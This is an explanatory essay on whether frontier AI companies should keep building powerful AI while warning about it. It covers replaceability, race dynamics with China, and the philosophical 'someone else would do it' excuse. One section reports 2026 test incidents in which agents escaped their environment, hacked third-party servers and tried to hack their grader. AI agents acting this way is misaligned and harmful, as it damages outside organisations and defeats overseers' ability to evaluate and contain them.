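# Should frontier AI developers speak publicly about risk and promote solutions?

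## What is the argument, and who makes it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, come up most often in this debate. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier developers. Leaders of several of these companies have said for years that the systems they are working towards could lead to catastrophe, even human extinction, but they continue to build them.

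They usually argue that abstaining would change little because other companies or countries would build the same systems anyway. On this view, a company that takes the danger seriously does more good at the front of the field, where it can study the most capable models, influence rivals and governments, warn the public and propose solutions. Some critics call this an excuse. Others think the danger is exaggerated, or that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms AI is already causing.

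The systems in question have several names. OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

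### The argument in four steps

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whether or not any one company takes part.
2. Whoever leads will shape how it goes.
3. A careful developer should therefore be among the leaders.
4. Its leaders should then speak openly about the risks and promote solutions.

Anthropic states the first three steps in one sentence of *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 document on the values it wants its models to have. The sentence describes "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

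That sentence starts with an "if", but in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, Amodei argues that the condition is true. He says the recipe for these systems is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation, and that if one company does not build them, "others will do so nearly as fast". This is the replaceability claim, that if one developer did not build a system, others would soon build much the same one. Amodei also makes a larger claim about countries. He argues that even if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop. The two claims need different evidence, since someone could believe that Anthropic's departure would hardly matter and still believe that governments could strike a deal.

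Step 2 is almost trivially true as stated, because leading companies would also be shaping the outcome if they made it worse. The argument needs the narrower "influence claim" that a developer at the frontier can make the outcome safer than it would be without that developer. OpenAI has relied on this claim since at least 2018, when it wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

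The influence would work partly through research. Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the most serious problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if such models turn out to be very dangerous, only someone working with them can produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic also says that commercial success pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. It hopes for competition it calls a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices press others to match them.

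The replaceability claim and the influence claim are in tension. If rivals would build much the same system soon after, it is not obvious what the careful developer's presence changes. Someone defending both claims has to hold that any one company has little effect on whether, or roughly when, powerful AI arrives, but that companies differ a good deal in how safely they build it. That position is coherent, but more restrictive than either claim alone.

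Step 3 also rests on a comparison with everyone else in the field. Each entrant makes that comparison for itself, so the same reasoning can lead several careful people to join the race and increase the number of competitors. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two co-founded OpenAI that year. Several people who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 later left and co-founded Anthropic. Musk later founded xAI. Hagy (2023) reported in *Fortune* that by July 2023 Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligent version that would not.

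OpenAI's Charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. Under these original terms, OpenAI's reason to lead no longer applies when an equally careful developer is ahead.

Step 3 gives a company a reason to do whatever staying at the frontier requires, even when its chief scientist thinks the field should not rush. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that around 2017 the company sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world. He now gives the same reason for steering research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work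 of building more capable successors. Yet he does not think a great acceleration of such research, at least in the short term, is the right thing for the field to do collectively.

### From building to speaking

A company could accept the first three steps and still keep quiet. Anthropic at first came fairly close to that. In March 2023, it explained that its motto had been "show, don't tell" and that it had focused on releasing safety research. It set out its strategy and its view of the dangers only then, because more people had become aware of AI progress.

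OpenAI's founders treated speaking publicly as a question of timing. In June 2015, according to a court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman proposed holding back a planned letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needs for safety. Musk agreed. One could defend the delay on the grounds that a working laboratory gets a better hearing, and Altman did expect more people to support the letter once it was out. But the founders started the laboratory without waiting for those constraints to be in place.

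Step 4 therefore needs its own premise, roughly that a good outcome depends on people outside the company, and that they will not act well or in time unless insiders tell them what they know. Amodei comes close to stating this in his January essay. He writes that the first task is for those closest to the technology to tell the truth about the situation, and the next is to convince policymakers, companies and citizens that it is urgent. Anthropic's 2023 document contains a stronger version, because it describes a case in which a warning would be most of what the company had to offer. If safety turned out to be unsolvable, the company's role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

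The premise could fail if listeners discount a warning from somebody who profits from the product, or if they mainly conclude that the product is powerful and worth racing for. Amodei himself thinks that badly made warnings do damage. He says sensational voices dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and contributed to the backlash in which AI's opportunities drove political decisions and its risks were ignored.

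Step 4 also combines two acts that can be done separately. Warning means passing on information about what the systems do and might do. Promoting solutions often means platforming a proposal, which is using a company's or leader's public standing to publish, host, fund or endorse it, whether the proposal is their own or an outsider's. A chief executive may be unusually well placed to describe how a model misbehaved in testing, but also have an obvious financial interest in which rules follow. Some statements fall between warning and promoting solutions. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it hoped for a global conversation about how to govern these systems and how to share their benefits and access to them, which raises questions without backing an answer. Amodei's January essay goes further and proposes defences against each risk it describes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario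 Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for those remedies than for its warnings.

### Two meanings of "regardless"

People who defend the companies sometimes sum up their case by saying that leading labs shape the outcome regardless. This can mean two things, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

It can mean that some lab will shape the outcome even if this one withdraws. That is the replaceability claim again, which bears on whether a company should build frontier AI at all but gives no one a reason to speak publicly about risk.

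It can also mean that the labs now at the frontier shape the outcome whether or not their leaders speak, because they choose what to train, which safeguards to add and when to release. In September 2026, OpenAI stressed that people at the company still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026). In June of that year, according to Daily Sabah, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models every four to six weeks. On this reading, an executive who says nothing in public still makes these decisions, and everyone else knows less about them.

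The argument against staying silent holds even if a company's withdrawal would slow AI development. It is stronger in that case, because the company bears more responsibility. Someone who wants Anthropic to close immediately can consistently want its leaders to say everything they know in the meantime.

The claim about silence also cannot justify building frontier AI, because former employees, academics and government testers can give warnings too. A company that wants its warnings to count in favour of its being at the frontier has to show that being there makes them better informed, or more widely heeded, than they would be from outside.

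### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two researchers whose work made modern AI possible. The heads of three leading developers had now said publicly that their own field might cause human extinction. The statement proposed no remedy, which is one reason so many people could sign it.

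Three years later, an incident gave this worry concrete support. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills using agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of their intended environment and, without being asked to, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also tried to hack the "grader", the software that scored their performance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says they acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", with agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group.

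No one was hurt and the economic damage was small. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails for the test. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one limit by not trying to manipulate people. He counts the rest of their behaviour as a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Other developers reported incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed within days that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported its case in early August.

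Both sides can use the incident. Defenders can say that the strongest evidence of danger so far came from a frontier developer's own testing, while critics can say that the attack would not have happened without the developer.

In September, several people inside the companies issued warnings. On the 6th, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and the same day Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that within days Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best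 but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

In his essay of the 12th, Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have employee-like access inside an AI company. That weekend, Altman agreed that progress should be slower than it could be. Unlike the signatories of 2023, they asked for specific constraints, including on their own companies.

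### Who stands where

The people who build frontier AI and warn about its risks are Amodei, Altman, Pachocki, Hassabis and, in his own way, Musk. They accept all four steps of the argument, or act as if they do, and disagree mostly about how fast to develop AI and who should be trusted to lead.

Other people in the industry think the warnings are exaggerated. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips train most of these models, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Huang doubts the danger much more than the technology's promise, and by September 2026 he was talking openly about the arrival of AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but has called the idea that AI threatens humanity preposterous. LeCun and David Sacks, previously the Trump administration's top AI adviser, have also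 argued that Anthropic wants regulation to sideline competitors. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

A third group takes the danger as seriously as Amodei does and concludes that development should stop. Stop AI activists dismiss the companies' commitments as empty words, in effect accusing them of safetywashing, which means presenting a company or product as safer than its conduct warrants. A company could answer that accusation with a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere company would lose too much by imitating it. Zvi Mowshowitz shares part of the activists' complaint without wanting a halt. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he agrees with Amodei about restricting chip exports but reads the January essay as a commitment to racing on the ground that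 others will go ahead regardless.

People who want no slowdown at all can also use the premise that others will go ahead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He starts from much the same belief about China as Amodei, and treats it as a reason to press on.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, speaks for critics who think the discussion is about the wrong harms. She thinks the real danger lies in present job losses, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Her objection applies to the fourth step of the argument, not the first three, because a leader can speak often and candidly about extinction while saying very little about what the company's products are doing this year.

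## If one leading developer stopped, would others build the same systems?

The argument for staying at the frontier starts from a prediction about rivals. When Amodei writes that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast", he is describing a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. People who agree with him may have any of three claims in mind:

- Someone else would build a comparable system eventually.
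- Someone else would build it about as soon.
- Someone else would build it about as safely.

Even if others would eventually build the same systems, one developer stopping could affect when those systems arrive and how safe they are. If the nearest rival needed ten more years, the world would have ten more years to work on safety. But a rival could also arrive a month later with much weaker safeguards. The companies' argument for continuing to build depends on rivals being nearly as fast and less careful. If rivals were slow, a careful developer could give the world more time by stopping, and if they were just as careful, its continued work would add little.

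There is much stronger evidence that others would continue at the same speed if one company stopped than if a whole country did.

### How close the rivals are

The most systematic evidence on timing comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standardized tests, into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, becoming the first of 17 models to lead between February 2024 and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the gains from one leader to the next have become smaller, so a change of leader now means less than it did in 2024.

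One company usually needs longer than seven weeks to overtake another, because that figure measures how long each model leads rather than each company. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's own o1, which led for another 98 days, so rivals needed more than six months to overtake OpenAI. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even if the rise is within the margin of error. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

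A company can also be close behind without ever taking the lead. In Epoch AI's scores from late May 2026, OpenAI's best public model had 159.4 points, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI's top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between OpenAI and Meta was less than four months of progress. In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too.

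Developers outside that group are further back. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. Even six months may be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

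Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two lags overlap heavily and should not count as independent evidence.

Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at six to nine months. Relying on a social media post, gentic.news quotes Amodei as saying that China would replicate the capabilities of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, within 12 months.

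With gaps this short, one company's departure probably wouldn't stop the others from eventually reaching the level it was heading for. It is harder to predict how long they would take.

### Would followers be as fast without a leader?

Epoch AI measured these lags while other developers could still copy the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They train models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. They can also adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, train on the same specialised data more cheaply, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. Spies can steal secrets. The article puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs could not follow the Americans in these ways.

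In the Stanford FSI interview, Chhabra gives a larger estimate of the gap without distillation, around 18 months. Anthropic wants governments to crack down on distillation, so it has a reason to make the effect look big. But ChinaTalk also estimates that the gap would roughly double without distillation.

If every American developer stopped, Chinese labs would probably take more than seven months longer to build the equivalent of the next American model, because they would have to work out how to build it themselves, with fewer chips. The delay would be much shorter if only Anthropic stopped, since followers could copy OpenAI and Google instead.

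A single company can still matter if it finds something new. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that do not reason this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its own reasoning model by January 2025. That is good evidence that others could copy the method once they knew it worked, but it doesn't show how soon they would have found it themselves. A developer is probably hardest to replace when it makes discoveries of this kind and easiest to replace when it scales up methods that everyone already knows.

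### Do careful entrants speed up the field?

The acceleration objection is that a developer who enters the race to make it safer also speeds it up, because the newcomer attracts money and talent, shows what is possible, and adds to the competition other developers face.

In a 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that people worried about AI safety had helped to found all three of the leading AI companies of the time. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander speculated that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place, under careful leaders, so that they could take their time checking their work instead of racing. He wrote that OpenAI's creation then "probably started a race" with DeepMind, and that Anthropic later presented itself as an even more careful alternative.

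Some of Anthropic's funding may have been new to the field. By Alexander's account, most of an early $580 million investment in the company came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities in which many people worry about AI risk. Anthropic's safety pitch had convinced them, and they would probably not have invested the same money in a developer that dismissed the danger.

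The effect on staff is less clear. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. But if they had other offers, many would presumably have worked on AI elsewhere.

These foundings also complicate the evidence that rivals catch up quickly. Anthropic, which eventually overtook GPT-4, was founded by people who had learned to build large models at OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would not have existed to replace it, at least not in the same form.

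Amodei accepts part of the objection. In the November essay, he says a leading company can do more to pull others towards better safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, but thinks its record supports the strategy overall. If Anthropic speeds up the field by being ahead, the field would have been at least somewhat slower without it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict claim that others would have built the same systems just as quickly.

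Nobody seems to know how much more slowly others would build the same systems if one leading developer stopped. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that one group found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is embarrassing for a company whose chief executive wants a slowdown, but it measures only Anthropic's own speed, not its effect on other developers.

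A little evidence also suggests that rivals don't always rush to fill a gap. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote in August that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" although the companies had no formal agreement. He compared them to Formula 1 drivers who slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because it was a columnist's impression of a few weeks when the White House was also planning to vet new models.

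### The case that restraint is possible

The replaceability claim often rests on a broader belief that somebody will always build a valuable technology. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, challenges this belief in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay published a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. She wrote mainly for people who feared that AI might kill everyone but dismissed slowing it down as hopeless.

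She has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but thinks the first guess should be "probably". She objects most to a double standard, in which people who would spend decades trying to design a safe superintelligence regarded persuading researchers and governments to hold back as absurdly ambitious.

Grace argues that the world leaves most possible technologies alone, including some that would be worth a lot of money. She gives these examples, among others:

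- The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year.
- Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, agreed to a moratorium and then to guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
- Scientists have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though countries might gain an advantage from them and have not explicitly coordinated. China imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies.
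- Concerns about safety or ethics have slowed nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering.

She adds that progress can stall even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from the mould until 1939.

Restraint also doesn't always need a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because people can see it would do them no good. Grace thinks dangerous AI could be similar. A system that would probably destroy its builders is worthless to them, so they would build it only if they misjudged the danger or cared more about some nearer reward. On this view, whether rivals would build what one developer stopped building depends partly on what they believe about the danger, and a convincing public warning could change their beliefs.

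The precedents are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. Cloning and gene editing are probably the best of them, because several countries held back without an agreement, but neither offered the quick commercial returns that AI companies already earn. Nuclear energy slowed but didn't stop. More importantly, none of these cases involved one company leaving while its competitors carried on. Regulators, professional bodies or widely shared norms restrained nearly everyone at once. Grace's examples are evidence against powerful AI being inevitable, but they give little reason to think that Anthropic could prevent it, or even delay it much, by closing.

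### The reply about China

Grace was partly answering Alexander, who had argued on Astral Codex Ten that a campaign against AI companies would most harm those that could be shamed. The lead would then pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he admitted were made up. He also noted that a thirty-year delay could transform safety research and change the answer.

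The companies next in line have changed since then. Based on the May 2026 scores, OpenAI and Google would be most likely to benefit if Anthropic left, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction. To justify staying on these grounds, Anthropic has to be safer than those two companies, which is harder to show than being safer than a company that ignores the danger.

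China is the more difficult case because American rules do not bind it. In September 2026 Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Donald Trump opposes slowing at all and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

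Several analysts think the US has more room to slow down than a lead of six to nine months suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk points out that if American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Ordinary safety rules would shrink it far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing might add 0.1% to the cost of training a major model.

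However, a large advantage in computing power may not produce an equally large lead in AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts America's computing power at five times China's but still expects China to be only three to six months behind, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. Anthropic said in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese labs were not far behind in the intelligence of their models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic blames the narrow gap on distillation, smuggled chips and access to American computing power through foreign data centres. If that is right, stricter enforcement could lengthen the lead. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says China has kept narrowing the gap despite existing restrictions, and could retaliate against new ones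 by limiting rare earth exports.

Others doubt that any lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, "get ahead first" can justify putting off a slowdown forever. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he wants Amodei to specify which capabilities the lead is in, how large it must be and how long it must last. He notes that a higher benchmark score does not by itself produce drones or factories. He also warns that Chinese leaders might attack before an overwhelming American lead became permanent.

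AI companies have encouraged people to see AI development as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration to tell him that America must win the "AI War". Companies that promoted the race are less justified in treating it as inevitable. Still, advertising is not the reason Chinese labs are only months behind rather than years.

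Grace argues that AI differs from a traditional arms race, in which one side can pull ahead and win. In her Time essay *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023), she argues that the eventual winner could be the AI itself. If neither America nor China can control what it builds, America gains nothing by building it first. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, so he thinks it matters a great deal who builds it first. Much of their disagreement about China depends on how hard they think it is to control such systems.

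### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 40% chance of building powerful AI first, and a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it does. If anyone else builds it first, the risk is 20%.

If the careful developer stays, the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. If it leaves, someone else is certain to be first and the risk is 20%, so staying looks better by four percentage points.

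Now suppose the developer's presence intensifies the race, so that everyone has less time for safety work and every risk rises by the same factor. At a factor of 1.25, the 16% risk becomes 20% and staying is no better than leaving. Above 1.25, staying is worse.

That threshold is sensitive to the other numbers:

| Chance that the careful developer is first | Its risk of catastrophe | Total risk if it stays | Factor above which staying is worse |
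|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 16% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 1.11 |
| 40% | 18% | 19.2% | 1.04 |

A developer only slightly safer than its rivals, as in the last row, can therefore do net harm by speeding up development even a little. A developer that also made its rivals safer could speed it up more without doing net harm. If it lowered their risk from 20% to 16%, the threshold in the first row would rise to about 1.47.

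The example fits the decision to enter the field better than the decision to leave it. It assumes the race calms down once the careful developer leaves. But if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep what they had learned from competing with it, and they could hire its staff and rent its chips. Someone could think founding Anthropic was a mistake and also that closing it now would make things worse.

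Nobody has measured any of the quantities in the example. Epoch AI's index ranks existing models, which is a poor guide to who will build powerful AI first when the typical lead lasts seven weeks. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are personal judgements, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for AI as a whole and does not compare developers. How much a careful developer intensifies the race would be even harder to measure, since it depends on what rivals would have done without that developer. The closest thing to an estimate is ChinaTalk's claim that Chinese labs would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones, but that is about a whole country's labs and about months of delay rather than the risk of catastrophe.

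## Does "someone else would build it" justify building it?

Even if a company is right that others would build the same systems just as soon if it stopped, it doesn't follow that building them is justified. A hired killer can truthfully say that his client would find somebody else, and few people would think better of him for it. But if all that matters about an action is the difference it makes, it is hard to say where his reasoning goes wrong.

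In the 1970s, the British philosophers Bernard Williams and Jonathan Glover discussed this problem using the example of a scientist who could take a job developing chemical weapons. They reached different conclusions, but neither implies that an AI company is always justified in building something because someone else would.

### George's job offer

In *Against Utilitarianism*, a selection from his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart, Williams imagines George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to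 someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

On a utilitarian view, which ranks actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this answer is right, let alone obvious.

Williams's main complaint is about responsibility. The utilitarian holds George as responsible for what a rival does in his absence as for what he does himself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* calls this doctrine "negative responsibility". Williams thinks that each person is specially responsible for his own actions, and he connects this with integrity, by which he means more than honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he asks in much of his work how moral theories can avoid alienating people from their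 deepest values and projects. If George must set aside his opposition to chemical weapons whenever a keener candidate is available, other people's choices determine what he spends his life doing.

The comparison with AI works best for someone who takes part in the field despite thinking it is doing something wrong. An engineer who would vote to ban frontier AI, but joins Anthropic to keep a less careful person out of the job, is in much the same position as George. Pachocki's position is fairly close, since he steers OpenAI towards recursive self-improvement while doubting that the field should accelerate in this way. Amodei's is less similar, because he wants powerful AI to exist if developers can make it safe. Building it doesn't require him to act against his convictions, though keeping pace with his rivals might.

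In other ways the developer's excuse is weaker than George's. Part of the case for hiring George is that he would do the job with less zeal. A frontier developer can't make that argument, since a company that works slowly soon stops being at the frontier. It has to do about as much as its rivals, but more safely. George would also be filling a vacancy in somebody else's laboratory, whereas the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic raised the money and created the jobs.

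Williams considers whether George's example might influence other people and dismisses the idea because George isn't a public enough figure. That reason doesn't apply to the head of a leading AI company.

### Glover's bandits

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Glover judges these cases by their total consequences, so he can't reject the excuse in the way Williams does. He starts by separating the claim that my contribution makes only a tiny difference from the claim that it makes none because someone else would do the same thing. People often confuse the two.

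He tests the claim about tiny differences with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. They plan a second raid but begin to have moral doubts, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each concludes that he has harmed nobody, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

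Glover's principle of divisibility holds that when many small contributions add up to a noticeable harm, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but each bandit has taken a hundred beans, as many as one villager's whole lunch.

By this principle, if several companies each speed up the AI race slightly, none can excuse itself by saying that its own effect is too small to measure. But the principle doesn't answer the claim that someone else would build it anyway. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the same number of beans are stolen. The principle also fits gradual harms better than sudden ones. Glover contrasts gradual harms with elections, in which one vote either tips the result or changes nothing. A catastrophe caused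 by the first system to escape human control would be more like an election.

Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help either. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include every relevant fact about the act. The scientist should then ask what would happen if everyone with his skills accepted such a job whenever an equally able person would otherwise take it, and the answer is that the weapons would be made anyway.

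### The side effects

Glover thinks that people who use the excuse usually overlook the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do more useful work instead, which his replacement probably wouldn't have done. Refusing on principle might also slightly discredit the work among colleagues. If the scientist takes the job, he can still campaign against chemical weapons, but Glover expects him to look like a hypocrite and persuade few people. Developers who warn about AI while building it have the same problem, unless being at the frontier makes people take their warnings more seriously.

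Taking the job also affects the scientist himself. Suppose he takes it intending to work as slowly as he can without being sacked. Glover warns that constant pretence is hard to confine to one part of a life, and that self-disgust can wear down the self-respect that moral behaviour depends on.

These effects may not outweigh a family's need for money, particularly if few people care what the scientist does. Glover says it could matter enormously if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell broke with the majority, but most people attract far less attention. Amodei and Altman are much closer to Russell than to George in fame, and they have plenty of other ways to make a living.

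If the side effects still favour taking the job, Glover thinks the scientist should take it. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him, because one person's refusal to take part in a wrong may harm other people. Glover recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who did only one good deed in her life. As a reward, an angel uses an onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

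If Anthropic's presence makes a catastrophe less likely, Glover would not want its staff to leave merely to keep their consciences clear. Williams would object to the word "merely" because George's reluctance expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and calling it squeamishness assumes that the utilitarian is right.

Glover's last conclusion is the most awkward for the companies. He says it may be better not to publicise the excuse even when it is sound. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains the worry that people who heard the argument would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. AI companies publish their own versions in essays and founding documents, where every competitor, investor and government can read that a responsible person may build a dangerous technology if others are going to.

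### When every developer uses the excuse

Three companies might each prefer that nobody build superintelligence for now. Each would stop if it knew the other two would, but it sees them building and carries on. Together they build something none of them wants yet, and each company's prediction that the others would keep building comes true because all three act on it.

Now suppose one of the three companies would go ahead whatever the others did, because it wants the money or thinks the danger is imaginary. The other two would then be right that someone else would build it, regardless of their own behaviour. An outsider would see three companies racing in both cases. The cases differ in how each company would act if it knew the others had stopped.

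Many people inside the industry describe something like the first case. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted in September that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but their proposals depended on others joining. This is good evidence that competition keeps people who would prefer to slow down from doing so. It gives little indication of how many others would race anyway, and one well-funded company might be enough to keep the rest going.

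Glover uses the word "spiral" for processes like a run on a currency, in which selling lowers confidence and leads more people to sell. Spirals can also run upwards, as when a small party wins enough votes for others to start taking it seriously. Similarly, a new AI company gives the next founder more reason to think that powerful AI is inevitable, while a company that visibly held back would give everyone a little less reason to think so. But Glover admits that it is often impossible to say where a spiral will begin or how fast it will move, so a company can't count on starting one.

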